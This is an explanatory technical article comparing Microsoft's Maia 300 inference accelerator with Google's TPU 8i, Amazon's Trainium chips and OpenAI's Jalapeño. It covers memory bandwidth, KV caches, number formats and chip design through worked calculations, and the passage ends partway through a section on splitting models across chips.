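# Microsoft's Maia 300 compared with Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and OpenAI's Jalapeño

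## What an inference chip does, and the four chip families

Maia 300 is an AI chip that Microsoft designed for its own data centres. Microsoft announced it on 12 October 2026 and expects production use to begin in 2027. It is the third generation of a line that began with Maia 100 in 2023. Three other companies already have their own AI chips. Google has the TPU (tensor processing unit), Amazon has Inferentia and Trainium, and OpenAI has Jalapeño.

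All four families are accelerators, meaning chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells across the industry are also accelerators, and most AI work still runs on GPUs. The chips in the four families are called custom chips because the company that runs each chip also designed it or commissioned the design. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale, while OpenAI mainly makes models.

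Maia 300 is for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Training comes first and uses data to adjust the model's weights. The two jobs share much of their mathematics but put the most demand on different parts of the hardware, and most of the design choices in these chips result from that difference.

### How a language model answers a request

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with incoming text. Training sets the weights, and they don't change during inference, however many people use the model.

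Software splits the user's text into tokens, units that are often parts of words. The model uses these tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A 500-word answer takes several hundred of these rounds.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt, and the chip can process all the tokens in parallel because they are available from the start. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so parallel work within a single answer is mostly impossible. As a result, prefill tends to demand heavy computation, while decode often waits on data from memory, according to Peddie (2026) in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*.

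A rough calculation shows why. Take a model with 70 billion weights, each occupying one byte. Putting one token through it takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. In decode for a single user, the chip has to fetch all 70 billion bytes from memory to perform those 140 billion operations, which makes two operations per byte. Prefill on a 1,000-token prompt fetches the same 70 billion bytes once and uses them for all 1,000 tokens, which makes 2,000 operations per byte. Modern accelerators can do some hundreds of operations in the time they need to fetch one byte. So prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, and decode for one user leaves them idle nearly all the time. (Many current models use only some of their weights for any given token. That changes the figures, but decode remains the phase that is short of data.)

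Operators recover part of this waste by batching, which means the chip fetches the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for many users together. Each user may get tokens more slowly when the chip serves more users at once. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google's engineers said at the conference that the cost of inference climbs quickly as the operator demands faster replies, because total output falls when each user gets tokens at a higher rate.

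Batching also doesn't help with the other large item in memory, the KV cache. A model processes each new token in the context of the earlier ones. In each layer, it computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the system stores them in the KV cache and rereads them for every new token during decode. Without the cache, generating the thousandth token would require reprocessing the 999 before it.

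The size of the cache follows from the shape of the model:

bytes of cache = 2 × layers × keys per token in each layer × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because every key has a matching value. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, each with 8 keys per token and 128 numbers per key. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up about 330 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 gigabytes, so three of them take up more room than the model's 70 billion weights would at one byte each. All users share the weights, but each conversation has its own cache.

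This explains Microsoft's choice of workloads for Maia 300. According to Peddie, the chip is meant for reasoning about very long texts, fast conversation, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for the user. Long contexts enlarge the stored state, and quick replies limit how many requests an operator can batch together. Agents call the model many times in succession, often with a context that grows at each step.

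Because prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware, an operator can also run them on separate groups of accelerators and send the KV cache from one group to the other. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) notes that Maia 300 works this way. Microsoft can size the two groups independently, with more hardware for prefill in a service that handles long documents and more for decode in a chat service.

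### Accelerators, memory and racks

An accelerator contains many small circuits that multiply and add, and nearby memory that supplies them with data. The two main kinds of memory are SRAM and HBM. SRAM is on the processor itself and is very fast, but it takes up space that could hold more arithmetic circuits, so a chip has only a little of it. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. It holds far more than SRAM but is slower to reach. A large model's weights and its users' KV caches mostly sit in HBM, and the chip copies portions of them into SRAM as needed.

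Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, and for decode it often matters more than the amount of arithmetic the chip can do. Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, explains that during inference data keeps travelling back and forth between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, which slows the work down. Maia 300's designers tried to reduce this traffic by keeping data in SRAM where possible and, where the chip has to use HBM, giving preference to a stack that is physically close.

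One accelerator is seldom enough, because the largest models do not fit in a single chip's memory and a popular service also needs memory for many KV caches. Companies therefore mount accelerators on trays, slide the trays into a rack (a cabinet-sized frame with its own power, cooling and network switches), and connect the racks to one another. Much of what Microsoft announced in October concerned the rack and the network, so comparing only the chips would leave that out.

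### How training differs

Training starts with the same computation as prefill, called the forward pass, in which the model takes in a stretch of text and predicts each next token. The training text contains the correct tokens, so the system can measure how wrong each prediction was, work backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust the weights slightly. It repeats this on more text an enormous number of times. The forward pass accounts for roughly a third of training's arithmetic, and inference consists only of forward passes.

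Ordinary training has no decode phase because the text already exists. It needs a lot of arithmetic and very good connections among thousands of chips to keep the updated weights consistent. Inference needs more HBM per unit of arithmetic and a larger share of SRAM than training does, according to ServeTheHome's account of Google's talk. Training and inference overlap more than they used to, because developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the system scores them. Generating those answers requires decoding during the training run.

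A chip designed to do both training and inference well has some circuits that only one of those jobs uses. Engineers call unused circuitry dark silicon. It takes up chip area and part of the power budget, which Google gave as a reason for making separate training and inference chips in its latest generation.

According to AFP's report on Maia 300, published in The Straits Times as *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026), Nvidia has had near-total control of the market for training chips, while large technology companies and rival chipmakers are now competing in inference. A company trains a given model once or a few times but runs it for as long as customers use it, and the amount of inference grows with every new user.

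### The announcement of 12 October 2026

Microsoft announced its plan on a Monday, in the week of the OCP Global Summit in San Jose. The summit is the annual conference of the Open Compute Project, an industry initiative for more open and efficient data-centre hardware (Patrizio, 2026, *OPC Global Summit*). Scott Guthrie, Microsoft's executive vice-president for cloud and AI, set out the plan in a blog post. A separate post, *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026), covers the engineering and includes a picture of a prototype chip. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, called the plan Microsoft's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon" in a post on X (quoted in Times of Oman, 2026, *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027*).

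In October, Microsoft had only a prototype, a set of specifications and a schedule to show. Peddie calls this "a plan with specifications attached", which seems fair. Production deployments of Maia 300 should begin in 2027, on a scale that Microsoft measures in gigawatts. The company also claimed 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", which it did not name.

The older Maia 200 is already in use. McCallion (2026), in *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative*, reports that it serves Microsoft Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and runs both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own MAI models. Guthrie said that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and Foundry, a service that businesses use to build AI applications, would follow by the end of 2026.

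Microsoft intends the Maia line as a whole to become the primary inference system for its own products and services. Reporters described this plan with varying certainty. Times of Oman called it an aim. Deutscher wrote that Maia will become the primary source of Microsoft's inference capacity "over time". Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft makes ‘biggest bet yet’ on its own silicon*, wrote that Maia chips will handle most of the AI work behind Copilot and Microsoft's other products.

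Microsoft's "most" can't be checked because the company did not say most of what, or by when. Peddie points out that it gave no share for Maia, whether in requests, computing power or money, and named no outside customers. The goal also covers only Microsoft's own products and services, so Microsoft could meet it and still buy many GPUs for customers who rent accelerators directly from Azure, its cloud business.

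Nvidia GPUs still power most of Microsoft's inference, according to Bloomberg's report on the announcement, which appeared in Chinese as Sina Finance's *微软准备在数据中心大规模部署自研芯片 规模达数吉瓦* (2026).

### How the press placed Maia among its rivals

Three news agencies all framed the story around Nvidia but differed in which other companies they mentioned. Reuters' *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026) named OpenAI as an example of an AI firm with its own chip and referred to Microsoft's "cloud computing rivals" without naming them in the text. AFP listed Nvidia, AMD (the other large GPU seller), Amazon and Google as companies bringing out new products for inference. Bloomberg named Amazon and Google as other developers of custom accelerators.

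Bloomberg also reports that Amazon and Google began developing chips earlier than Microsoft and that observers regard them as ahead. The earlier start is documented, but Bloomberg does not identify the observers or say what they measured. Being ahead could mean having better chips, more chips in service, more outside customers or more mature software, and a company might lead on one of these while trailing on another.

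When Microsoft launched Maia 200 in January, it claimed better performance per dollar than Amazon and Google, as IT Pro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator* reported. The October announcement led with an efficiency comparison to GPUs instead, so readers can't use it to rank Maia 300 directly against a TPU or a Trainium.

### The four families

On the day of the announcement the four families stood as follows.

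| Designer | First chip | Current chip and date of announcement | In service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Maia 100, 2023 | Maia 200, January 2026; Maia 300, October 2026 | Maia 200 yes; Maia 300 due in 2027 |
| Google | First TPU, 2015 | TPU 8t and TPU 8i, 2026 | In preparation at the time of Hot Chips 2026; customers use the previous generation, Ironwood |
| Amazon | Inferentia, 2018 | Trainium3, December 2024 | Yes, since December 2025 |
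| OpenAI | Jalapeño, 2026 | Jalapeño, June 2026 | First racks planned for the second half of 2026 |

Microsoft announced Maia 100, which it called its first in-house AI accelerator, in November 2023. It described the chip's purpose broadly, as running AI workloads in the cloud. According to IT Pro, the goals included training as well as powering services such as Copilot. Maia 200 had a narrower purpose. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) presents it as Microsoft's first chip and system "optimized specifically for AI inference", and Maia 300 continues in that direction. Microsoft announced Maia 200 26 months after Maia 100, and Maia 300 less than nine months after that. The shorter gap may overstate the programme's speed, because the Maia 300 announcement came months before any production use.

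Google has been making these chips the longest. Its first TPU, a plug-in card for inference, entered service in its data centres in 2015. The second was for training, and Google then roughly alternated between the two purposes, according to ServeTheHome. The eighth generation has two chips in one year, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Google's reasons for the split included the wider range of applications and the rise of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network and so greatly increase traffic between chips. Google now designs TPUs for cloud customers too, though its internal workloads still strongly influence the designs.

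Google uses two current chips for training and inference, Amazon uses one for both, and Microsoft has a current design only for inference. ServeTheHome says that Google is the only hyperscaler to build its own hardware for both jobs and that the others have concentrated solely on inference, which is about right for Microsoft since Maia 200 but wrong about Amazon. Amazon's chips come from Annapurna Labs, a design company it bought in 2015, and began as two lines: Inferentia, announced in 2018 for inference, and Trainium, announced in 2020 for training. Trainium has since become the main line and is now used for inference as well, so the names are no longer a good guide to what each chip does. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has trained models on Trainium2.

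OpenAI, the newcomer, unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June 2026. It designed the chip with Broadcom, an American chip company that has long worked with Google on TPUs. When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership in October 2025, they planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's position among the four is unusual because Microsoft's Maia 200 already runs OpenAI's models for Azure customers. Once Jalapeño is in service, a request to an OpenAI model could run on OpenAI's own chip, Microsoft's chip or an Nvidia GPU, depending on where the customer sent it.

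## Memory and arithmetic inside each chip

Memory bandwidth and peak FLOPS limit how fast an accelerator can produce text. Makers quote memory bandwidth in terabytes per second (TB/s). Peak FLOPS is the most floating-point operations the chip can do in a second, and makers quote it in petaFLOPS (thousands of trillions of operations per second). The peak depends on the number format. Both Maia chips, for example, can do twice as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers (FP4) as on 8-bit numbers (FP8).

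### How long one decode step takes

A chip can fetch the next block of weights while it multiplies with the current one. The two jobs overlap, so a decode step takes about as long as the slower of them:

time per step = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak FLOPS)

A dense model uses all of its weights for every token. With 100 billion weights at 4 bits each, it fills 50 GB and needs about 200 billion operations per token. Maia 300 has a bandwidth of 18 TB/s and an FP4 peak of 13.8 petaFLOPS, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft представила ИИ-ускорители Azure Maia 300* (2026). Ignoring the KV cache, the chip needs 2.8 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.0145 milliseconds to do one token's arithmetic. With a single user, its arithmetic units are therefore busy for about half a percent of the step.

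Each further user in the batch adds 0.0145 milliseconds of arithmetic but no reading, since all users share the weights. Extra users add almost no delay until the batch reaches about 190 simultaneous requests, when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that, each extra user slows down all the others.

The same calculation for Maia 200 uses 7 TB/s and 10.1 petaFLOPS, from its designers' paper *Maia 200* (Xu, Heddes and colleagues, 2026), and gives 7.1 milliseconds and about 360 requests. The inputs for Google's TPU 8i are Google's published 8.6 TB/s and 10.1 petaFLOPS, and those for Trainium3 are Amazon's 4.9 TB/s and 2.5 petaFLOPS. Trainium4 is not yet a product. *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (智东西, 2026) reports that Amazon set targets for it at re:Invent, its cloud conference, in December 2026. They are ten times Trainium3's computing performance, five times its memory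 bandwidth and twice its memory capacity, with a launch in the second half of 2027. The Trainium4 row assumes that the tenfold figure refers to FP4.

| Chip | Reading the weights once | Arithmetic per request | Requests at which arithmetic catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 | 7.1 ms | 0.020 ms | about 360 |
| Maia 300 | 2.8 ms | 0.014 ms | about 190 |
| TPU 8i | 5.8 ms | 0.020 ms | about 290 |
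| Trainium3 | 10.2 ms | 0.079 ms | about 130 |
| Trainium4 (targets) | 2.0 ms | 0.008 ms | about 260 |

Chips can have low numbers in the last column for different reasons, so the column doesn't rank them. Maia 300's number is low because its memory is fast, while Trainium3's is even lower mainly because its 4-bit arithmetic is slow. In theory, Maia 300 would produce 69,000 tokens per second at 190 requests, and Trainium3 would produce under 13,000 at 130 requests.

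The calculation also assumes that both numbers in every multiplication have 4 bits. Operators often keep the weights at 4 bits and the data flowing through the model at 8 bits. The FP8 peak then applies, and the crossover on Maia 300 falls to about 95 requests.

Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits their speed. Amazon's open model Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion of them for any one token, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). Different requests need different experts, so the chips read nearly all the weights for a large batch but use each weight for only about a twentieth of the requests. The batch therefore has to be about twenty times larger than for a model that uses every weight for every token. On chips with Maia 300's ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth,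 that would mean nearly 4,000 requests spread over the group of chips that holds the model.

In prefill, even a single long prompt takes far more time for arithmetic than for reading the weights. A 10,000-token prompt needs about 2,000 trillion operations on the 100-billion-weight model, which take 145 milliseconds at Maia 300's peak, while reading the weights takes 2.8 milliseconds. (This leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which add a few percent at that length.) Maia 200 would need 198 milliseconds for the same arithmetic. Microsoft therefore put most of the improvement into decode, since Maia 300 reads the weights 2.6 times as fast as Maia 200 but handles a long prompt only about 1.4 times as fast.

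Real chips fall short of both ceilings, especially the memory one. Xu and colleagues timed 6,143 matrix multiplications on Maia 200, in sizes that occur in inference. When arithmetic limited the speed, the chip reached up to 96% of its peak in FP8 and over 99% in BF16, a 16-bit format. When memory limited the speed, it reached at most 56% of peak bandwidth, which they attribute to the smaller size of those matrices. At 56%, the 7.1 milliseconds in the table become nearly 13. A full model may do better, because the test fetched each matrix separately from HBM and wrote the result back, while a model can start loading one layer's weights during the previous layer's arithmetic. These are Microsoft's own measurements, and the researchers chose not to compare them directly with other companies' chips.

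### Adding the KV cache

The KV cache makes decode depend on memory even more. Take a model with the same shape as Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers and 8 KV heads (sets of keys and values) of dimension 128, but store each value in 8 bits instead of 16. At 131,072 tokens of context the cache takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1 byte × 131,072 ≈ 21 GB

or half that with 4-bit values.

A model's designers choose its number of KV heads. A model runs many comparisons between tokens in parallel, and in older designs each comparison had its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several comparisons share one set. Xu and colleagues use the example of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model in which 28 comparisons per layer share 4 KV heads. Its 16-bit cache for 16,384 tokens takes up 0.94 GB, compared with 6.6 GB if each comparison had its own set. Ergo saves memory in another way, by limiting three out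 of four of its attention layers to a window of recent tokens, so those layers store comparatively little in a long conversation.

The 100-billion-weight model's weights take up 50 GB, which leaves 238 GB on Maia 300. If each conversation needs the 21 GB cache, that is enough for 11 conversations, or 22 with a 4-bit cache. TPU 8i has the same capacity, so it can hold the same number. With an 8-bit cache, Maia 200 has room for 7 and Trainium3, with 144 GB in all, has room for 4. Maia 300 would therefore run out of memory well before the 190 requests at which its arithmetic would take as long as its memory reads.

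More memory capacity would not make arithmetic the limit for long conversations. On Maia 300, the arithmetic for each extra request takes 0.0145 milliseconds. In that time the chip's memory can deliver about 260 MB, which is the 8-bit cache for roughly 1,600 tokens. If the average conversation is longer than that, each extra request adds more reading time than arithmetic time, however large the batch. With a 4-bit cache, the threshold is about 3,200 tokens. Agents and document analysis, two of the workloads Microsoft has in mind, can easily exceed both figures.

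When the memory is full, a decode step has to read nearly all of it, which takes 16 milliseconds on Maia 300, 31 on Maia 200, 33 on TPU 8i and 29 on Trainium3. Xu and colleagues give 20 to 30 milliseconds per token as an example of what a service promises its users. Maia 300 could fill its memory with long conversations and still stay within 20 milliseconds, at least at peak bandwidth. Maia 200 would have to stop at 4 conversations to meet that limit, leaving part of its memory unused.

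Microsoft says a full Maia 300 rack can produce up to seven times the tokens of a Maia 200 rack. The new rack holds twice as many accelerators, so Peddie puts the gain per chip near 3.5. That is more than the 2.6-fold gain in bandwidth and much more than the 1.4-fold gain in arithmetic. But in this example, under a 20-millisecond limit, Maia 200 produces about 205 tokens per second with 4 long conversations, and Maia 300 produces about 690 with 11, which is 3.4 times as many. Under a 30-millisecond limit, Maia 200 can handle 7 conversations and the ratio drops to 2.8. A 3.5-fold gain per chip is therefore plausible, but it depends on the workload as well as the chip, and the coverage of the announcement doesn't specify which workload Microsoft had in mind.

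### How Maia 300 is put together

Maia 200 is a single piece of silicon measuring 26 by 33 millimetres. That is about the largest area a chipmaking machine can expose at once, so Microsoft could not make the next chip much larger without dividing it up. Small dies are also easier to make. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is roughly e^(−defect density × area). At an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 42% of dies of Maia 200's size would be free of defects, compared with 81% of dies a quarter as large. (Manufacturers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the bad parts, so the real difference is smaller.)

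Maia 300 consists of several chiplets in one package. According to Deutscher, four do the computing. A control chiplet manages power to the main components and collects operating data, and two more move data into and out of the accelerator. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the compute chiplets with N2P, a version of its 2-nanometre process. Peddie adds that the memory controllers are also on separate dies from the compute circuits, which Microsoft tuned for bandwidth, connectivity and cost. Circuits that drive signals off the chip gain little from the newest process, so there is not much reason to pay for it there.

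Maia 300 has eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, around its chiplets, for a total of 288 GB. Maia 200 has six stacks of the older HBM3E and 216 GB. Both have 36 GB per stack, so the extra capacity comes entirely from the two additional stacks. The extra bandwidth comes mostly from the newer memory, which delivers about 2.25 TB/s per stack, compared with 1.17 TB/s in Maia 200. Nvidia's Rubin, the GPU that Maia 300 will compete with in data centres, also has 288 GB, and Deutscher puts Maia 300's bandwidth about 20% below Rubin's.

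Because the chip is divided, a compute chiplet can reach the memory stack beside it faster than a stack on the far side of the package, where the data has to cross other chiplets. Maia 200 had a uniform memory organisation, and Peddie reports that Maia 300 has a non-uniform one, so software has to place data close to the chiplet that will use it. If the eight stacks divide evenly, each of the four compute chiplets has two nearby, with 72 GB and 4.5 TB/s between them. A program that places its data well gets the full 18 TB/s across the four chiplets. Bad placement sends traffic across the package and probably reduces that bandwidth, though Microsoft's headline figures don't show by how much.

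### Memory that software controls

ServerNews describes Maia 300's SRAM as a scratchpad, which means that software decides what goes into it and when. Most processors use caches instead, in which the hardware keeps recently used data by a fixed rule and the programmer has no direct say. (A cache in this sense has nothing to do with the KV cache.)

Xu and colleagues explain why Microsoft chose scratchpads for Maia 200. A cache has to record which data it currently holds and check that record on every access. The extra circuits take about 30 to 35% more area and energy and lengthen each access by 10 to 15%. In return, a cache can handle unpredictable memory accesses, but AI models rarely need this. For most of a model's layers, the sequence of reads and writes depends only on the sizes of the matrices, so a compiler can plan all the data movement in advance. The main exception is the mixture-of-experts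 step, in which the experts for each token are selected during the run. For this step, small control processors next to Maia 200's arithmetic units start data transfers that software has set up ahead of time.

The paper estimates that managing memory in software can save up to a factor of four in cost and energy over caches. That figure deserves caution because it comes from a worst-case theorem that compares a cache with a perfectly managed scratchpad half its size, and no compiler manages memory perfectly. When other researchers moved a set of scientific programs from caches to scratchpads by hand, the average speed-up was 13%. AI workloads are more predictable than those programs, so their speed-up should be larger, but the paper doesn't measure it directly.

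Maia 200, for example, has four clusters of nine or ten tiles each. A tile contains a tensor unit, which multiplies matrices, a vector processor for the other steps, and 3 MiB of SRAM (about 3 million bytes), which holds the numbers the tensor unit is working on. The tensor unit does 65,536 multiply-and-add pairs per clock cycle in FP4, or 262 trillion operations per second at 2 GHz. At that rate, 36 to 40 tiles would deliver 9.4 to 10.5 petaFLOPS, a range that includes Microsoft's figure of 10.1. Each tile's SRAM holds enough data for more than 700 cycles of work, and in that time separate data-movement engines can bring in the next batch from the cluster's shared SRAM or from HBM.

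Operators can also adjust Maia 200's clock speeds to the job. Prefill needs both fast arithmetic and fast memory. During decode, operators can slow the arithmetic circuits and leave the memory at full speed, which saves power while still producing nearly as many tokens.

Maia 300 keeps this general approach. According to Peddie, new instructions in its vector engine speed up two operations that occur constantly in inference: softmax, which turns a token's comparison scores into weights, and converting numbers between formats.

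### Fewer bits per number

Halving the bits per number halves the data a chip has to read, which during decode helps as much as doubling the bandwidth, but it also reduces precision. An FP4 number in its usual form has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so it can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Most weights are much smaller than 0.5, so FP4 on its own would round nearly all of them to zero. The MX formats, a standard from the Open Compute Project, avoid this by giving each block of 32 numbers a shared scale, an 8-bit power of two. In MXFP4, the 4-bit version, a block with a scale of 2⁻⁸, or about 0.0039, can hold values up to 6 × 0.0039 = 0.023. A weight of 0.0100 falls between two available values, 0.0078 and 0.0117, and is rounded to 0.0117, an error of 17%. Such errors affect a model's results surprisingly little, because each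 output adds up thousands of products and many of the errors cancel. With the shared scale included, each number takes 4.25 bits, so the 100-billion-weight model takes 53 GB in MXFP4, slightly more than the 50 GB in the example.

Maia 200 already supported MXFP4. For Maia 300, Peddie lists an "enhanced" version of MXFP4, storage formats with fewer than 3 bits per value, and hardware to convert them. The chip doesn't have to do arithmetic in those storage formats. According to Xu and colleagues, Maia 200 can store data in one format and compute with it in another, and a unit on the chip converts the data as it passes through. A Maia 300 system could presumably keep weights below 3 bits in HBM and widen them just before the multiplication. The example model would then occupy less than 37.5 GB, and reading it would take at most 2.1 milliseconds instead of 2.8.

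Microsoft executives Borkar and Dighe, in a post that Deutscher quotes, say that narrower formats allow larger models, longer contexts and more simultaneous sessions for the same power. They are right about memory, but whether users get equally good answers depends on the model as much as on the chip.

Amazon has tried to reduce the loss itself. According to Diamant (2026), in *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI*, Trainium4 will store 4-bit numbers with trellis coding, built into the hardware, which reaches 98% of the theoretical precision limit. Information theory shows that for numbers that follow a bell curve, as weights roughly do, 4 bits per number allow an average squared error as low as 1/256 of the variance. Rounding each number separately to the best 16 values leaves about 2.4 times that error. Trellis coding encodes a whole sequence together, so the values available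 for one number depend on the codes of the numbers before it. The sequence can then match the original more closely with the same number of bits. Trellis coding is usually hard to use because decoding has to keep up with the memory, but decoding in hardware removes much of that difficulty.

If Amazon's figure holds for real models, Trainium4 would need 8-bit arithmetic for sensitive parts of a model less often than its rivals. Comparing the chips by peak FP4 throughput would also be less meaningful, because a 4-bit number would be more precise on one chip than on another.

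### TPU 8i and Trainium

Google focused on SRAM. TPU 8i has 384 MB, three times as much as the previous TPU and more than the 272 MB that Dighe and Levin give for Maia 200. Google says the extra room lets the chip keep more of the KV cache close to the arithmetic units. In the example above, each token's cache takes 164 kilobytes at 8 bits, so 384 MB holds about 2,300 tokens, and fewer in practice because the chip needs some of the space for other data. That is enough for a short chat, but a conversation of 131,072 tokens would need the SRAM of 56 chips. For long contexts, TPU 8i therefore depends on its HBM like the others, and its HBM has less than half the bandwidth of Maia 300's.

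Amazon designed Trainium around tiles, which are rectangular blocks of a matrix that the hardware moves and multiplies as units. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) contrasts this with Nvidia's GPUs, which began as graphics chips built to run many small threads and gained special units for AI over successive generations. Trainium3 has eight cores with 32 MiB of SRAM each. Software manages that memory, as it does in Maia and the TPU but less so in a GPU.

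Trainium3 is weak at FP4. It accepts 4-bit numbers but processes them no faster than 8-bit ones, so a 4-bit model takes up less memory and is quicker to read, but its arithmetic runs no faster. The Trainium4 targets suggest that Amazon means to fix this. Those targets have risen since a year earlier, when they were six times the computing performance and four times the bandwidth of Trainium3. 智东西 attributes much of the increase to AI agents, which ran hundreds of experiments on power use in parallel, did work in under a week that used to take months, and made one important training circuit 30% more efficient.

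Amazon's newest hardware relies much more heavily on SRAM. On 1 December 2026 the company introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a new chip built around SRAM. Trainium3 does the prefill and the new chip does the decode (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Ergo produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and peaks at 2,200 with the new chip.

HBM would struggle to do this, as the formula for the decode step shows. At 4 bits, Ergo's 55 billion active weights fill 27.5 GB. Reading them 2,200 times a second for a single user takes about 60 TB/s, more than the combined HBM bandwidth of three Maia 300 chips. Some systems need less because they guess several tokens ahead and check them in one pass. SRAM can supply this bandwidth, but it takes up far more silicon per byte. Even the 50 GB example model would fill the SRAM of 130 TPU 8i chips, and Ergo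 at 4 bits is eleven times as large. Amazon's approach therefore suits customers who will pay more for very fast replies, such as programmers waiting for an agent to finish. Trainium3SR is still in limited preview, and the launch coverage doesn't give the size of its SRAM or the number of chips used to reach 2,200 tokens per second.

### The specifications side by side

A dash in this table means that none of the sources gives a figure. The Trainium4 column follows from Amazon's multiples of Trainium3.

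| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 | TPU 8i | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (targets) | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | TSMC, 3 nm | TSMC N2P, 2 nm (compute chiplets) | – | 3 nm | – | – |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | – |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | about 24.5 TB/s | – |
| SRAM | 272 MB | – | 384 MB | 256 MiB | – | – |
| Peak FP8, petaFLOPS | 5.1 | 6.9 | – | 2.5 | – | – |
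| Peak FP4, petaFLOPS | 10.1 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 2.5 | about 25 | – |
| TDP | 750 W | 950 W | – | 700 W (estimate) | – | – |

Jalapeño's column is empty, so the calculations above can't include OpenAI's chip. Its memory bandwidth and peak FP4 throughput would be enough to add it to the decode table, and its HBM capacity would show how many long conversations it can hold in memory.

The sources disagree about Maia 300's TDP, the heat that its cooling must remove in sustained use. ServerNews gives 950 W, while the headline of Schilling (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300*, has 1 kW. The lower figure is the better one to use, since it is more exact and ServerNews labels it as the TDP, and 1 kW looks like the same number rounded up. Microsoft's claim of about twice Maia 200's memory bandwidth per watt doesn't settle it. At 950 W the ratio is 2.03, and at 1 kW it is 1.93. (The rack draws much more than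 96 times either figure, because it also has to power switches, host processors and cooling.)

The power figures for Maia 200 also differ between sources. A table in heise's *Microsoft Azure* gives an estimated 880 W, but Microsoft's launch post, *Maia 200*, lists 750 W, as do the engineering paper and ServeTheHome's (2026) report on Microsoft's Hot Chips talk. The 700 W for Trainium3 comes from the same row of estimates in heise's table, so it may be off by a similar amount.

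That table derives from a comparison of Maia 200 with Trainium3 and Google's TPU v7 (Ironwood), which Microsoft published when it launched Maia 200 in January 2026. Maia 200 had 10% more FP8 performance than TPU v7 and twice as much as Trainium3. It also had four times the FP4 performance of Trainium3, while the comparison gave no FP4 figure for TPU v7. In BF16, TPU v7 was almost twice as fast as Maia 200. Dighe and Levin called Maia 200 the highest-performing custom accelerator in any cloud, which on this evidence was true only for the low-precision formats. Those formats matter most for a chip that mainly runs finished models, so the claim was reasonable at the time.

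TPU 8i has since replaced TPU v7 as Google's inference chip, so the January table is out of date. TPU 8i matches Maia 200's peak FP4 performance and has more HBM, bandwidth and SRAM. On paper, Maia 300 puts Microsoft back ahead of Google, with the same memory capacity as TPU 8i, 37% more FP4 performance and twice the bandwidth. But it won't be in production before 2027, and in the second half of that year it should have to compete with Trainium4, which Amazon is targeting to have a third more bandwidth and 80% more FP4 performance than Maia 300.

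## How the chips are joined together

The 100-billion-weight model in the earlier examples fits on one Maia 300, but the largest models don't. At 4 bits each, Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights take up 550 GB. That nearly fills two Maia 300 chips or four Trainium3 chips, leaving little room for the conversations' caches.

Operators also split models that would fit on one chip across several, because each added chip brings its own memory bandwidth. If eight Maia 300 chips each hold an eighth of the 100-billion-weight model, they can read all of it in 0.35 milliseconds, instead of the 2.8 milliseconds a single chip needs. But the chips then have to exchange intermediate results many times for every token.

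### Ways to split a model

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden vector, and much of a layer's work is multiplying this vector by one large matrix of weights and then multiplying the result by another. Each chip holds some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second. It can do both multiplications without data from the other chips, but the result is only a partial sum. The chips then add their partial sums, and each chip needs the total before it can continue. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. A typical layer needs two, one after the attention step and one after the feed-forward step, which holds most of the weights.

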